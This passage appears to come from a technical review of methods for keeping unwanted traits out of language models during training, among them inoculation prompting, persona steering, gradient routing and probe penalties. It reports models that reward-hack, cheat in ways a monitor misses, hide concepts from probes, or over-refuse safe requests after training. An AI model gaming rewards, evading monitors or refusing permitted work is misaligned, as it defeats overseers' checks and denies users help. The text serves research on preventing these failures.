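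Inoculation prompting is the easiest method to try, because it changes only the training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on playful, brief responses, using a prompt that asked for brevity. The model became almost as playful as it would have with a neutral prompt, but hardly any briefer. Riché and colleagues cite a more realistic result, in which reward hacking led to 75 to 90 percent less emergent misalignment with inoculation.

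However, prompts can often still elicit the unwanted trait. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code while inoculating them with a prompt that described a malicious assistant. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but "You are evil" easily brought back the misalignment, and "You write insecure code" brought back some of it. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11 to 2 percent without a system prompt, but the rate rose to 13 percent under some other prompts.

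Preventative steering can have side effects that standard tests of ability miss. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught hallucination or sycophancy. At the highest steering strength, the models still expressed the hallucination trait at a level of 70 percent or more. Steering changed general knowledge scores by at most 2.1 points but affected refusals much more. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the success rate of attacks that tried to elicit harmful answers from 72.3 percent to 4.4 percent.

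That side effect was welcome, but steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of the same attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small increase may be noise. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably weakened the models' refusals, so part of the large drop may have come from steering counteracting that damage.

### Evidence on gradient routing

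Gradient routing controls where in the network learning happens. In Cloud and colleagues' version, each example comes with a mask $m$ for certain activations. The forward pass is unchanged, but the gradient that flows back through those activations becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\;\rightarrow\; m\odot\frac{\partial L}{\partial z},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A zero in the mask blocks learning through that activation.

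Cloud and colleagues tested whether this could remove a subject from a small language model. They trained the model on children's stories and routed the updates from stories about forests into extra neurons. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, deleting these neurons reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. They suggest that once the extra neurons respond to forests, these neurons also absorb what the model learns from unlabelled forest stories. The method made the model worse at predicting other stories, in proportion to how much data they had routed.

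Ward and colleagues adapted the method to reward hacking. They added two sets of weights to a frozen model. Responses that a monitor flagged updated only the first set, while unflagged responses updated both. The researchers deleted the first set after training. They also trained the second set by itself on separate coding problems that did not allow cheating.

In the puzzle with three kinds of cheating, this reduced all cheating to nearly zero, although the monitor detected only one kind. On a version where cheating was impossible, the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The result probably differs from that of a reward penalty because flagged cheating kept its full reward during training, so the model had little incentive to look for a kind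 the monitor would miss.

The method can fail if the model comes to cheat on every attempt, because it then never produces an honest solution to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the weights that the designer deletes. When Ward and colleagues left out the separate training of the remaining weights, performance fell to near zero in two of six small test environments. They also chose monitors with simple blind spots, so it isn't clear how well the method works with a language model as the monitor.

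### What can happen to a penalised concept

Penalising an internal measurement of an unwanted concept lowers the measurement, but doesn't always stop the network from relying on the concept. The concept may move to a direction that the penalty doesn't cover, or persist in a form that a linear probe can't detect but later layers can decode, such as a product with another feature. The penalty may also remove the concept from the layer, which is a problem if the network needs it for something else.

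For this reason, some critics argue against any training on internal measurements, which Zvi Mowshowitz called "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. They worry that the training will spoil the tools developers use to notice bad behaviour. Fel and colleagues found that this does happen, but that a new linear probe could still read the concept in most of their experiments. Their largest model had 32 billion weights, and they leave open whether the result holds for the largest models and training runs.

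When the penalty comes from a probe on the model's own activations, training can lower it by changing what the model writes or by changing how the model represents the same text. Blocking the gradient through the probe's score removes the direct pressure to change the representation, and this precaution already has good support. On the number puzzles, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98 to 57 percent when gradients passed through its score, but only to between 87 and 90 percent when they were blocked. The penalty stopped the cheating in both cases.

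### Checks after training

The most important check is how the model behaves when the proxy and the intended concept give different answers, as with waterbirds on land. The test cases should also be chosen to reveal overcorrection. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on the sycophancy test if the user's objections were always wrong, so the test also needs conversations in which the user is right. After inoculation, the developer should repeat the test under prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt, contradict it or share its keywords.

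The result is also worth comparing with two alternatives that are easy to run, a penalty along a random direction and ordinary training with a lower learning rate. If either does as well, the chosen concept direction probably contributed little.

The developer should next run the original probe on the trained model, then fit a new linear probe at the same layer, then a nonlinear one, and then try later layers. If the original probe fails but the new linear one works, the concept has moved to a different direction. If only the nonlinear probe works, a linear penalty or ablation no longer reaches the concept. In the sycophancy experiment, the probability that the original direction ranked a sycophantic reply above a firm one fell from 98.1 to 93.1 percent, while a new linear probe ranked them perfectly. The developer should also shift the activations along the new direction to test whether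 the model still relies on the concept.

At least one measure should be kept out of training and out of the choice of $\lambda$ and checkpoint. For example, Fel and colleagues rewarded Mistral 7B for text that a frozen copy of the model represented as harmless. Within 50 updates, its score on a test of harmful answers fell from 0.70 to 0.01, and the original probe still worked. But the share of safe but dangerous-sounding requests that it answered also fell, from 98 to 80 percent. After 400 updates that share was 40 percent, and the model's replies to harmful requests had become long, moralising monologues. The harmfulness score remained excellent, so detecting the damage required a separate test of helpfulness.
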